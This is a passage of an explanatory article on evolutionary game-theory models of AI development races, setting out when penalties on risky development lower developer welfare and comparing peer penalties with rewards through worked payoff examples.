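# Over-regulation of beneficial AI innovation: when penalties on all risky development reduce social welfare

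## The claim and the race model behind it

In the game theory of AI development, over-regulation is the loss caused when a penalty for skipping safety precautions holds back work that would have done more good than harm. The idea comes from models of technology races, in which the first developer to reach a goal takes most of the reward and any developer can go faster by dropping tests and reviews. Penalizing every developer who drops them is often a remedy when the danger is high. But when the danger is low and the time saved is large, the same penalty leaves developers in these models worse off on average than no penalty at all.

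Suppose two firms are racing to release an AI tool that writes advertising copy, for a market worth $10 million to the winner. Full safety testing extends the work from 67 weeks to 100. If both firms test, they split the money and earn $50,000 each per week of work. If both skip the tests, they split the same money sooner and earn $75,000 a week, but each runs a 10% chance that a flawed product wipes out its gains, which reduces its expected earnings to $67,500. A fine heavy enough to make both firms test would therefore cut their expected weekly earnings by about a quarter. If the chance of ruin is 60% instead, untested development is worth only $30,000 a week, but neither firm wants to be the only one that tests, because it would lose the race. In that case, the same fine helps both firms by raising their expected weekly earnings to $50,000.

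Han (2022) makes the general claim in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that unconditional sanctioning lowers social welfare under certain conditions of a short race, "leading to over-regulation of beneficial innovation". An unconditional sanction is a penalty on all risky development, regardless of its actual risk or what the developer has promised. The fine in the example is unconditional if it applies to both an untested advertising tool and an untested surgical robot. A race is short when the prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is far larger than the income from an ordinary round of work.

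### Three papers

The argument comes from The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos in Lisbon, and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded part of the work.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled the AI race in *To regulate or not* because no adequate data on it existed. The numbers in the model are illustrations, not estimates of any real market. They concluded that regulation helps only in some races. In short races with low risk and a large gain in speed, a misplaced rule "would destroy this significant social welfare gained through innovation". At this stage the warning was based on a comparison of payoffs. The only sanction in the model was that a risky developer, if detected, lost one round's income.

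The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, followed in 2020 with more careful wording. The subtitle's "race for AI supremacy" became "an Idealised AI Race". The preprint's abstract had warned against "blindly imposing regulations", while the new one warned against imposing them "for all risk and timing conditions", which makes it clearer that the objection is to uniform regulation rather than to regulation in general.

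The second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), introduced actual penalties. In its model, a safe developer could give up some of its own speed to slow down a risky rival or speed up a safe one. When punishment slowed the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot, risky developers became rarer even in low-risk races where everyone did better by taking the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues called this effect over-regulation. They plotted the frequency of risky development, and the loss of welfare follows from the payoffs, since everyone in those races earned more when development was risky.

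Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) started from that result in the third paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They argued that the problem was applying the same penalty whatever kind of race was under way. A regulator could in principle punish risk-taking only where it does harm, but would have to know each project's risk and speed beforehand. They proposed instead letting developers pledge to be safe and punishing only those who broke the pledge. They posted the preprint in April 2021, and the journal *Technology in Society* published the paper online that December and in print in 2022. A short conference summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, presents the results of all three papers together.

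### The race

The model describes a race for supremacy in one domain of AI, such as a particular product market. According to *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, the researchers' article for general readers in The Conversation, there are hundreds of such races, and they differ widely in aim and length.

Two developers compete over a series of rounds. In each round, each developer chooses safe or risky development (SAFE or UNSAFE in the papers). Safe development follows all safety precautions, which costs money, and proceeds at speed 1. Risky development skips them, which costs nothing, and proceeds at a higher speed, s. Six quantities define the race. The values on the right are ones Han and colleagues use repeatedly in their examples.

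| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of safety precautions, per round | 1 |
| b | Ordinary benefit from the market, per round, which the two developers share | 4 |
| s | Speed of risky development (safe development has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | Race length: rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| p_r | Disaster probability for a developer who always skips precautions | varies |

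A safe developer needs W rounds to finish and a risky one needs W/s, which in the example is 100 rounds against about 67. In the 2021 papers W is an average, because after each round there is some probability that the race needs another. With the example values, the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe developer's race, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4, so the race counts as short.

The disaster probability covers the whole race rather than a single round. It rises in proportion to how often a developer skips precautions, so a developer who skips them half the time faces a probability of half p_r, and one who never skips them faces no risk. A developer hit by a disaster loses everything it has gained. In the basic model the disaster affects only that developer, though the 2019 preprint also examines disasters that a rival shares.

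Leaving the prize and the disaster aside for a moment, one round of the race pays the developer in the left-hand column as follows.

| | Rival develops safely | Rival takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Risky** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The developers divide the benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Two safe developers are equally fast, so each gets half and bears the cost of its precautions, which leaves 1 with the example values. When a safe developer faces a risky one, the safe developer gets 1 part in 2.5 and still bears the cost, which leaves 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The risky developer gets 1.5 parts in 2.5 and has no such cost, so it keeps 2.4. Two risky developers split b evenly and keep 2 each. In this table, a developer earns more per round by taking risks, whatever the other does, and two risky developers each earn more than two safe ones.

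Han and colleagues originally included a seventh quantity in this table, the probability that someone detects risky development in a given round. A risky developer who was detected earned nothing for that round, and a safe rival collected all of b. They dropped this quantity from the table in the two later papers because it doesn't affect the outcome of short races, though it matters a good deal in long ones.

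Next come the prize and the disaster. The main comparison is between a developer who is safe in every round and one who takes risks in every round. Their average payoffs per round, over the whole race, are these:

| | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-risky rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always risky** | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

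Two always-safe developers finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round plus the ordinary income from the first table. With the example values, that is 50 + 1 = 51. An always-safe developer who meets an always-risky one never wins and earns only the ordinary income of 0.6. The always-risky developer wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, which adds sB/W = 150 per round to its ordinary income of 2.4, for a total of 152.4. This total is then multiplied by 1 − p_r to account for the chance of losing everything. Two always-risky developers also finish in W/s rounds but split the prize, so each earns 77 per round before the same reduction.

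The payoff to a safe developer who meets a risky one does not change with p_r, which amounts to assuming that nobody gets the prize when the winner suffers a disaster. A real firm might well take over the market after a reckless competitor collapsed. Allowing for that would raise the payoff to safety in the pairing where safety does worst.

The papers also include a third type, a conditional developer, who starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. This reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it achieves little in a short race because a one-round head start is enough to win the prize. Han and colleagues found that adding the conditional type to a short race left the outcome unchanged.

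### How behaviour spreads

Developers in the model do not work out the best reply to their rivals. They copy whoever is doing well. This is the approach of evolutionary game theory, which, as Han recounts, began in 1973 with John Maynard Smith and George Price's analysis of contests between animals. The population consists of Z developers, usually 100, and each one's success is its average payoff against all the others. From time to time a developer compares itself with another and adopts the other's behaviour with probability

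1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly payoffs sway the decision. Equal payoffs make the choice a coin toss. If the other developer earns 50 more, the probability of copying is 62% when β is 0.01 and above 99% when β is 0.1, and both of these values appear in the papers. Mistakes are possible, since a developer will sometimes copy one who earns less.

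Occasionally a developer tries a behaviour at random. Han and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that each new behaviour either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population is therefore almost always either all safe or all risky, leaving only the question of which state it spends more time in.

The risk-dominance test answers this. Behaviour A is risk-dominant over behaviour B when a lone A has a better chance of taking over a population of Bs than a lone B has of taking over a population of As. In a large population this holds when

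(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B),

where each term is the payoff to the behaviour named first.

The reason lies in the copying rule. When k developers follow A, let d(k) be the average payoff of the As minus that of the Bs. The odds that A gains a follower at the next change, as against losing one, are e^(βd(k)). To take over, a lone A has to pass through every mixture from 1 follower to Z − 1, and so does a lone B coming from the other end. The ratio of their chances is the product of the odds along the way, which is e raised to β times the sum of all the d(k). That sum works out at

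(Z − 2)/2 × [(A against A) − (B against B)] + Z/2 × [(A against B) − (B against A)].

With 100 developers the two weights are 49 and 50. In a large population they are practically equal, so which behaviour wins depends only on how the two pairs of payoffs compare. This is because, as a behaviour spreads from rare to universal, the developers who follow it meet others who do the same about half the time on average, so both kinds of encounter count equally. The value of β affects how decisive the result is but not which behaviour wins.

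In a race with the example values and a disaster probability of 75%, an always-safe developer earns 51 against another safe developer and 0.6 against a risky one, for a total of 51.6. An always-risky developer earns 38.1 against a safe developer and 19.25 against another risky one, for a total of 57.35. Risky development therefore passes the test and is the selected behaviour, even though a developer facing safe rivals earns more by staying safe (51 rather than 38.1) and a population of safe developers earns over twice as much as a population of risky ones. Safety loses because safe developers earn so little against risky ones while the population is mixed. By the formula above, with β at 0.01, a lone risky developer is about 24 times as likely to take over a safe population as a lone safe developer is to take over a risky one, and the population spends about 96% of its time in the all-risky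 state.

### What the papers mean by social welfare

Selection depends on all four entries of the averaged table, but the main welfare comparison uses only two: what developers earn when all are safe and what they earn when all take risks. The two comparisons can give different results, as they do at 75%. The possible combinations of results divide races into three zones, and a penalty is warranted in only one of them.

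"Social welfare" in these papers is the average payoff across the population of developers, so "developer welfare" is a more accurate name. Han and colleagues write in the baseline paper that AI development should benefit developers and interested users alike, but the calculation includes no user's payoff. It leaves out both the benefit to a customer who gets a useful product a year early and the harm to a bystander injured by a faulty one.

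On this measure, the low-risk case looks much as it did for the two advertising firms. At a disaster probability of 10%, developers earn an average of 69.3 per round if all are risky and 51 if all are safe. When developers copy one another, the population becomes risky without any intervention. A penalty strong enough to make everyone safe would therefore reduce the average developer's payoff by 18.3 per round. This loss is what "over-regulation" refers to in the claim.

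The result depends heavily on averaging payoffs per round. Two risky developers divide the same prize as two safe ones, so when everybody speeds up, nearly all the gain comes from collecting it sooner. Over a complete race, the ranking is reversed. A developer in an all-safe population collects 5,100. One in an all-risky population would collect about 5,133 if nothing went wrong, but the 10% chance of losing everything lowers its expected total to about 4,620. Averaging per round suits firms that go straight from one race into the next or that benefit from early delivery itself. For a firm that runs a single race and does not mind waiting, the penalty in this example would raise expected earnings.

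## When risky development leaves developers better off

In a short race the prize outweighs ordinary income so heavily (50 per round against 1 for two safe developers in the example) that two simple conditions describe the outcome. If we ignore ordinary income and the cost of precautions, and count in units of B/W (the prize per round of a safe developer's race), the table of average payoffs shrinks to this:

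| | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-risky rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always risky** | (1 − p_r) × s | (1 − p_r) × s/2 |

### The welfare boundary

Developers do better on average when all are safe than when all take risks if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r) × s/2. This rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The right-hand side is the share of time that risky development saves, which is one third when s is 1.5. Developers as a group gain from taking risks as long as the chance of losing everything is smaller than that share.

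Ignoring ordinary income makes little difference here. For the example values, the boundary is 33.8% under Han and colleagues' full condition and 33.3% under their simplified one.

### The selection boundary

The risk-dominance test, which determines the behaviour that spreads by copying, adds up each row of the table. Safe development passes if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r) × (s + s/2), which rearranges to

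p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 the boundary is 0.78. With ordinary income included it is 77.5%.

The factor of 3 comes from the race between a safe developer and a risky one, where the risky developer wins the whole prize. It also gets half the prize when it ties with another risky developer, so its total across the two kinds of race is one and a half prizes. That is three times the safe developer's total of half a prize, which comes from its tie with another safe developer.

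If a safe and a risky developer instead always split the prize equally, each behaviour would collect two half-prizes, and safe development would pass the test whenever p_r exceeded 1 − 1/s, which is also the welfare boundary. Developers who copied one another would then end up with whichever behaviour was better for all of them. The two boundaries differ only because the winner takes the whole prize.

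The gap would also narrow if the prize went to the safe rival, rather than to nobody, when a risky winner suffered a disaster. Safe developers would then earn p_r instead of 0 against risky ones, and the selection boundary would fall to (3s − 1)/(3s + 2), or 0.54 for s = 1.5. The welfare boundary would not change, because it compares populations in which everyone behaves alike.

### The three zones

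Han and colleagues use the two boundaries to divide short races into an innovation zone, a dilemma zone and a compliance zone. For s = 1.5, each developer earns 0.5 if all of them develop safely, regardless of p_r, and 0.75 × (1 − p_r) if all of them take the risky approach.

| Zone | Disaster probability | Better for developers on average | Selected behaviour | Example: all-risky payoff, against 0.5 for all-safe |
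|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** | Below 0.33 | Risky | Risky | 0.675 at p_r = 0.1 |
| **Dilemma** | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Risky | 0.3 at p_r = 0.6 |
| **Compliance** | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | 0.075 at p_r = 0.9 |

Without any penalty, developers' average earnings fall as the risk grows, from 0.75 at no risk to 0.5 at the welfare boundary. They keep falling to about 0.17 just below the selection boundary, because developers continue to copy risk-takers. Above that boundary, safe development takes over and earnings jump back to 0.5. The low point is one sixth for any value of s, so developers at the top of the dilemma zone earn a third of what they would earn if all were safe.

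A larger speed advantage widens the innovation zone and narrows the other two. At s = 2 the boundaries are 0.50 and 0.83, and at s = 3 they are 0.67 and 0.89. The dilemma zone is widest when the advantage is small. If skipping precautions makes a developer only 5% faster, the zone runs from about 0.05 to about 0.68. Being 5% faster benefits developers as a group very little, but it is enough to take the whole prize from a safe rival, so risky development spreads even when it ruins two developers in three.

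### Where a penalty can help

In the dilemma zone, developers copy one another and end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. At a disaster probability of 60%, a penalty that made every developer act safely would raise the average payoff from 0.3 to 0.5, before counting the cost of the penalty itself. No developer can achieve this gain alone, because a single safe developer among risky ones never wins a prize.

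In the compliance zone, safe development spreads without a penalty, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would have no effect there. That holds for long-run behaviour, but safe development can take time to spread. At a disaster probability of 90%, a lone safe developer among 99 risky ones earns 0.6 per round with the example values, while the others earn about 7.8. Safe developers earn more than risky ones only once there are at least 18 of them among the 100, and until then safe development depends on chance and copying mistakes to spread. Han and colleagues accept that some encouragement could be useful in this zone while developers are still trying things out. A temporary penalty might have the same effect, though it would speed up a change that the model already predicts.

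In the innovation zone, risky development is both the selected behaviour and the better-paid one, so a penalty has nothing to correct. One might still hope that a mild penalty, which made only some developers safe, would do some good. It wouldn't, and the reason is easiest to see by adding up what both developers in a race earn:

- Two safe developers earn 1 between them.
- Two risky developers earn (1 − p_r) × s between them, which is 1.35 at a disaster probability of 10%.
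- A safe and a risky developer also earn 1.35 between them, all of which goes to the risky one.

Making one developer in a risky pair safe therefore leaves the pair's total payoff unchanged, and making both safe reduces it. Average payoffs in this zone stay level or fall as more developers become safe, whatever the mix of behaviours in the population. A penalty that slows developers down or takes money from them lowers payoffs further.

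By the same reasoning, a regulator who cared only about developer welfare should promote risk-taking here, and Han and colleagues suggest that this might help when developers are slow to copy success. With the example values, promotion would change almost nothing, because nearly all developers already take risks. Even if β is only 0.001, so that payoffs barely influence whom developers copy, the population spends more than 99% of its time in the all-risky state throughout the innovation zone.

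### Developers who copy their rival

Adding the conditional developer, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, barely shifts these boundaries in a short race. Against an always-risky rival, it develops safely for one round and takes risks for the remaining 66 or so. This raises its ordinary income from 0.6 to about 1.98 per round, but it still wins none of the prize.

Replacing always-safe developers with conditional ones in the risk-dominance test moves the selection boundary only from 77.5% to 76.9%. Without ordinary income, the boundary is 1 − 1/(3s) in both cases. If anything, the formula favors the conditional developer, because it leaves out the chance of disaster for a developer who takes risks in all rounds but one. The welfare boundary doesn't move, because conditional developers who meet one another stay safe throughout.

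Including a copier that opens with a risky move changes the results somewhat. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) included one in a model with the same speeds and ordinary payoffs, but with a prize of 100 and an average race of nine rounds. With fairly strong selection, the most successful behaviour was always-risky when the maximum disaster probability was 10%, the copier that opens risky when it was 60%, and the copier that opens safe when it was 90%.

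The risky opener takes a risk in the first round and then copies its rival. Against an always-safe rival, that one risky round puts it half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, its disaster probability is about 7%, compared with 60% if it took risks in every round. But when two risky openers meet, each copies the other's risky first move, and both take risks until the end. A population of risky openers therefore behaves just like an all-risky one. At this 60% risk level, copying changes which type of developer prevails but doesn't make development safer.

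The innovation zone is also much smaller in this version. Going faster helps a developer win but does not shorten the race, so the prize comes no sooner. With the payoffs Fernández Domingos and Han use, all-risky development beats all-safe development only when the maximum disaster probability is below about 13%.

### What "unsafe" means in the innovation zone

"Unsafe" development can be best for everyone without contradiction, because "unsafe" is a label for a move in a game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game. They warn that SAFE and UNSAFE denote actions in the experiment and do not measure how safe a model is in general. They describe the risky option as "a genuine gamble rather than a free speed advantage".

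Risky development in the innovation zone leaves developers better off on average, but some lose everything. At a disaster probability of 10%, developers in an all-risky population average 69.3 per round because each has a 90% chance of earning 77 and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. If 100 developers take this gamble, about ten lose everything. The zone contains gambles with a favourable average return to the developers who take them, so a crashed advertising tool and a poisoned water supply count the same if the developer loses the same amount in each case. A gamble's place in the zone is therefore little evidence that it is harmless.

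Even developers may not be better off with a higher average payoff. In the model, a gamble averaging 52 per round is better than the certain 51 in an all-safe population. A cautious firm might prefer the certain 51, especially if the bad outcome is bankruptcy. If developers valued income by its square root, a common way to represent moderate caution, they would prefer the all-risky population only if the probability of disaster were below about 18%, rather than 33%.

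"Innovation" is a loaded word too, since risky developers in the model only reach the prize sooner than safe ones and don't invent anything that safe ones would miss.

The boundary of the zone also depends on comparing full precautions with none at all. Han and colleagues mention intermediate levels of precaution as a possible extension, and the model's own rules are enough to work out a simple case. Suppose that every developer skips precautions in a share x of its rounds. Its average speed is then 1 + x(s − 1) and its disaster probability is x × p_r, so each developer earns

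(1/2) × [1 + x(s − 1)] × (1 − x × p_r).

With s = 1.5 and a full disaster probability of 30%, which is inside the innovation zone, developers who always skip precautions earn 0.525 and those who always take them earn 0.5. Developers who skip precautions in two thirds of their rounds earn 0.533, more than either. Taking risks in every round is best for the group only when the disaster probability is 25% or less. Between 25% and 33%, a rule that required precautions some of the time could raise developer welfare, even though requiring them all the time would lower it.

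## Penalties and rewards given by rival developers

A safe developer in the dilemma zone cannot win against a risky rival, but it may be able to slow that rival down. Han and colleagues added a penaliser to their 2021 model of incentives, a developer that is always safe and slows down any rival that takes risks. They suggest that a real firm could do this by reporting a competitor's misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to share knowledge or collaborate with it. These steps take effort, so they also slow the penaliser down.

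The penalty starts in the round after the rival's first risky move. From then on, the rival moves at speed s − s_β instead of s, and the penaliser at 1 − s_α instead of 1, where s_β is the speed the rival loses and s_α is the speed the penaliser loses. Both reductions stay the same while the rival keeps taking risks. A speed can fall to zero or below, and a negative speed would mean that the penalty destroys work already done. In this model, only safe developers impose penalties, and only on risky ones. Han and colleagues note that a firm might also slow a competitor for purely selfish reasons, such as by cyber-attack, but leave this out of the model.

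Two penalisers who race each other have nothing to penalise, so they earn the same as two ordinary safe developers, 51 per round with the example values.

### Penalties that cost as much as they inflict

Suppose that the penaliser loses exactly as much speed as it takes from its rival. The risky developer then stays ahead by the same margin in every round and still wins, provided that it moves forward at all. The penaliser gets none of the prize, just like an ordinary safe developer. But the risky developer now needs longer to win. It covers s steps in the first round and s − s_α in each later one, so it finishes after

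r = (W − s_α) / (s − s_α)

rounds. If each side loses a speed of 1, the race lasts 198 rounds instead of 67, and the prize is worth about 50 per round to the risky developer instead of 150, before allowing for disaster.

As before, we can ignore ordinary income and count in units of B/W. In the risk-dominance test, a penaliser collects 1/2 against another penaliser and 0 against a risky developer. A risky developer collects (1 − p_r) × s/2 against its own kind and (1 − p_r) × W/r against a penaliser. The penaliser's total is larger when

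p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The longer the race drags on, the lower this boundary gets. (The paper's text says that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet. This must be a slip, because the formula and the paper's own advice to slow the rival as much as possible both call for a larger r.) For s = 1.5 and W = 100, the boundary falls like this:

| Speed lost by each side | Rounds the risky developer needs | Penalisers are selected above |
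|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | Never finishes | 0.33 |

The term 2W/r shrinks towards zero as r grows but never becomes negative, so the boundary cannot fall below 1 − 1/s, the welfare boundary where the innovation zone begins. An equal-cost penalty can therefore shrink or even remove the dilemma zone without discouraging any risk-taking that benefits developers as a group. In the innovation zone, two risky developers earn more than two penalisers, and a penaliser who never wins against a risky rival cannot make up the difference.

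In a short race, a penalty can work even when it hurts both sides equally. A safe developer who meets a risky one has already lost the prize, so it loses only a little ordinary income by slowing itself down. A penalty can help even when it hurts the penaliser more than the rival. If the penaliser gives up 1.5 to take 1 from its rival, the boundary is still about 0.60. In the standard models of cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishment by contrast promotes good behaviour only if it hurts the punisher much less than the punished.

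Han and colleagues conclude that safe developers should slow their opponents as much as they can, but the last rows of the table show drawbacks. A penaliser that gives up a speed of 1.25 moves backwards, and when both sides lose 1.5, neither ever finishes. Such deadlocks become rare once penalisers have taken over, because penalisers don't obstruct one another, but until then they leave customers with no product. A risky developer that is still moving eventually collects the whole prize, so the penalty would hardly matter to a firm that runs a single race and does not mind waiting.

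### When the penaliser wins the race

A penalty can slow the risky developer much more than the developer that imposes it. In one case from Han and colleagues' later paper on safety pledges, the risky developer's initial speed, s, is 1.5 steps per round. After the first round, the penalty reduces that speed by 1, to 0.5, and imposing it reduces the penaliser's speed by 0.3, to 0.7. The risky developer has a half-step lead, which the penaliser makes up within three more rounds. The penaliser finishes the 100 steps after about 142 rounds, when its rival has covered about 72.

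With the example values, the penaliser earns about 71.5 per round and the risky developer about 1.7. The disaster probability does not affect either figure, since in this model a disaster strikes only a risky developer that wins or ties. The risk-dominance test then compares these totals:

- A penaliser earns 51 against another penaliser and 71.5 against a risky developer, which adds up to 122.5.
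- A risky developer earns 77 × (1 − p_r) against another risky one and 1.7 against a penaliser, which adds up to 78.7 even if there is no risk at all.

Penalisers therefore beat risky developers at every level of risk, including levels at which everyone would be better off taking risks. At a disaster probability of 25%, which is in the innovation zone, two risky developers earn 57.75 each and two penalisers earn 51 each, so the average developer loses 6.75 per round when penalisers take over. This loss comes entirely from slower development, because penalisers who meet only one another never impose penalties.

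The penalty goes too far here because it helps the penaliser win. A penaliser earns more against a risky developer than against a safe one (71.5 rather than 51), so it gains from having rivals it can penalise. Han and colleagues set selfish interference aside, but a penalty that harms its target so much and the penaliser so little has much the same effect on the race, even if the penaliser's motive is safety.

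The model's payoffs also determine when this happens. The penaliser has to keep moving forward, which requires s_α to be less than 1, and it has to be faster than its slowed-down rival:

s_β − s_α > s − 1.

In words, the penalty must cost the rival more speed than it costs the penaliser, by at least the amount that the rival gained from skipping precautions. For s = 1.5, the difference has to exceed 0.5. If both conditions hold, penalisers are selected whenever

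p_r > 1 − (3 − 2s_α)/s,

which is always below the welfare boundary. How far below depends on the sanctioner's cost. With a cost of 0.3, the formula gives a negative number, so the penalty suppresses risky development throughout the innovation zone. If the cost were 0.9 and the penalty stopped the rival completely, the boundary would be 0.20, and only races with a disaster probability between 20% and 33% would be affected.

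A larger speed advantage makes risky development more valuable to developers and harder for rivals to suppress with a penalty of fixed size. At s = 2, a penalty that slows the risky developer by 1 and the penaliser by 0.3 leaves them moving at 1 and 0.7. The risky developer still wins, so the penalty no longer suppresses beneficial risk-taking. With this penalty, the risky developer wins if its initial speed is above about 1.7. In this model, beneficial risk-taking is therefore most exposed to peer penalties when the gain in speed is modest.

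### Why some risky developers remain

Even when penalisers beat risky developers, risky development does not disappear, because ordinary safe developers can replace the penalisers. In a population made up entirely of penalisers, an ordinary safe developer earns the same as everyone else, since nobody takes risks and so nobody has to pay to penalise them. A single such developer has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over through random copying alone. Once ordinary safe developers have taken over, risky developers can exploit them. After risky development has spread, penalisers can return, and the cycle repeats.

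The time the population spends at each stage depends on how easy each step is. With the strong penalty that takes little from the penaliser, a disaster probability of 25% and β at 0.01, a lone risky developer has a 47% chance of taking over a population of ordinary safe developers. A lone penaliser then has a 15% chance of taking over from the risky ones. Both steps are much easier than the slow drift from penalisers to ordinary safe developers, so the population spends about 92% of its time in the all-penaliser state, 6% in the all-risky state and 2% in the ordinary safe state. Adding penalisers to the race lowers the average payoff from 57.75 to about 51.4.

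In the dilemma zone, at a disaster probability of 60%, the same penalty cuts the time spent in the all-risky state from nearly 100% to between 2% and 3% and raises the average payoff from 30.8 to about 50.5. Both this benefit and the harm in the other zone occur because penalisers win against risky developers whatever the risk.

The drift towards ordinary safe developers depends on the assumption that new behaviours appear very rarely. If a few risky developers were always around, ordinary safe developers and penalisers would no longer do equally well. With equal costs of 1, ordinary safe developers would do slightly better, because they avoid the cost of penalising and lose the prize either way. In the pledge paper, Han and colleagues call a similar type a second-order free-rider, meaning someone who benefits from punishment without contributing to it. With the strong, low-cost penalty,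 penalisers would do better, because a developer who didn't penalise would miss out on the prize. The constant presence of risk-takers would then help to keep penalisers in place, and the penalty would overshoot even more reliably.

### Rewards for safe rivals

Han and colleagues also gave safe developers the option of helping one another. Their rewarder is always safe and speeds up any safe rival by s_β, at a cost of s_α to its own speed. Real firms could do this by supporting safety-conscious competitors, exchanging knowledge with them or lending them staff. In units of B/W and without ordinary income, the payoffs are these:

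| | Against a safe rival | Against a risky rival | Against a rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 + s_β |
| **Risky** | (1 − p_r) × s | (1 − p_r) × s/2 | (1 − p_r) × s |
| **Rewarder** | 0 | 0 | (1 + s_β − s_α)/2 |

An ordinary safe developer that meets a rewarder accepts the help, gives none back and wins the whole prize at speed 1 + s_β. Two rewarders speed each other up and share the prize. A rewarder neither helps nor hinders a risky developer, so the risky developer earns the same as it would against any other safe rival.

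Rewarders pass the risk-dominance test against risky developers if (1 + s_β − s_α)/2 is greater than (1 − p_r) × 3s/2, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

If the speed boost from a reward equals its cost, the selection boundary is the ordinary 1 − 1/(3s), and rewarding achieves nothing. Rewards improve on ordinary safe development only if they add more speed than they cost. With a boost of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the boundary for s = 1.5 drops from 0.78 to 0.44. Penalties can help even when the harm they inflict is smaller than their cost.

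The inequality also shows why rewards don't have the same potential to overshoot. Rewarders can take over from risky developers only if what a rewarder earns among other rewarders (the left-hand side) exceeds three times what a risky developer earns among other risky ones (the right-hand side). At a disaster probability of 25%, the boost would have to exceed the cost by about 2.4, making two rewarders working together more than twice as fast as two risky developers.

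Even if rewarders took over in the innovation zone, safe developers who give no rewards would soon replace them. When the boost and the cost are both 1, such a developer earns 201 per round against a rewarder, who earns 1. But these safe developers earn so little against risky developers that risky development would then return. In the simulations, rewards never significantly reduced risky development in the innovation zone.

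The same weakness keeps rewarders rare everywhere. A rewarder gives up some of its own payoff whenever others behave well, so in a safe population it does so in every race. A penaliser loses nothing there, because it acts only when others behave badly.

### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 developers with either penalisers or rewarders added. They set s to 1.5, both speed effects to 1 and β to 0.01. The figures are the shares of time spent in each state.

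| Disaster probability | With penalisers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| **25% (innovation zone)** | Risky 100% | Risky 100% |
| **75% (dilemma zone)** | Risky 34%, safe 31%, penalisers 35% | Risky 90%, safe 10%, rewarders 0% |
| **90% (compliance zone)** | Safe 50%, penalisers 50% | Safe 100% |

Neither penalties nor rewards change behaviour where no change is needed, but penalties work far better in the dilemma zone. With the example payoffs, the average developer would earn about 40 per round with penalisers and 22 with rewarders, compared with 51 if everyone were safe. Penalties work better because they reduce what a risky developer gains from racing a safe one, which rewards don't affect.

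Rewards lead to less risky development than penalties when their cost is high but they add much more speed than they cost. In simulations with a cost of 1.5, a speed effect of 3 and a disaster probability of 75%, Han and colleagues found risky development 26% of the time with penalties and 16% with rewards. When they raised β to 0.1, so that developers followed payoffs more closely, risky development rose to 72% with penalties and fell to 0% with rewards.

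Under these conditions, penalisers and risky developers stop each other's progress. A few penalisers in a risky population earn very little, and they earn more than the risky developers only when they number about 29 out of 100. Rewarders need only about 19, because two rewarders earn 126 each when they meet. Reaching these numbers is harder the more closely developers follow payoffs. Once rewarders have displaced the risky developers, ordinary safe developers quickly displace the rewarders. The rewarders' share in the results rounds to 0%, but they make it possible for safe development to return to a risky population.

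Allowing both penalties and rewards does not secure the advantages of both, because penalisers, too, accept help from rewarders without returning it and so drive them out. When Han and colleagues put all four types in one population, with both speed effects at 1 and a disaster probability of 75%, the population was risky 41% of the time, safe 27%, penalising 32% and never rewarding. They infer that if developers are left to organise themselves, penalties are more likely to survive than rewards. That is a concern because penalties can also deter risky development that would benefit society.

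### Advice for unknown and high risks

Han and colleagues recommend rewards as the safer choice when a technology's risk is still unknown, which they consider the usual situation. Data on a new technology's effects usually become available only after people have used it for some time, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. In support of rewards, they cite Britain's history of public rewards for innovation and similar proposals for Covid-19 vaccines. If the risk is clearly high enough early on, they favour penalties as the stronger tool, and suggest that strict sanctions might suit new aircraft models, medical products and biotechnology.

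Preferring rewards protects developers from over-regulation, but it may leave them stuck in a dilemma. In the simulations with equal speed effects of 1, penalties did at least as well as rewards at all three levels of risk, and much better at 75%. A regulator or industry body that knew only that imposing penalties would slow the penaliser considerably would have little reason to choose rewards. The argument for rewards applies when penalties might slow the penaliser so little, and its rival so much, that the penaliser wins the race. Even then, decision-makers would have to weigh avoiding over-regulation at low risk against preventing disasters at higher risk.

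Rewards would also probably have to come from outside the race, since developers who give them soon lose out to those who only receive them. Han is more cautious in his 2022 overview, writing that neither simple sanctions for risky development nor simple rewards for safe development could fully solve the problem, because data on risk are usually limited.

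## A regulator's penalty on every risky developer

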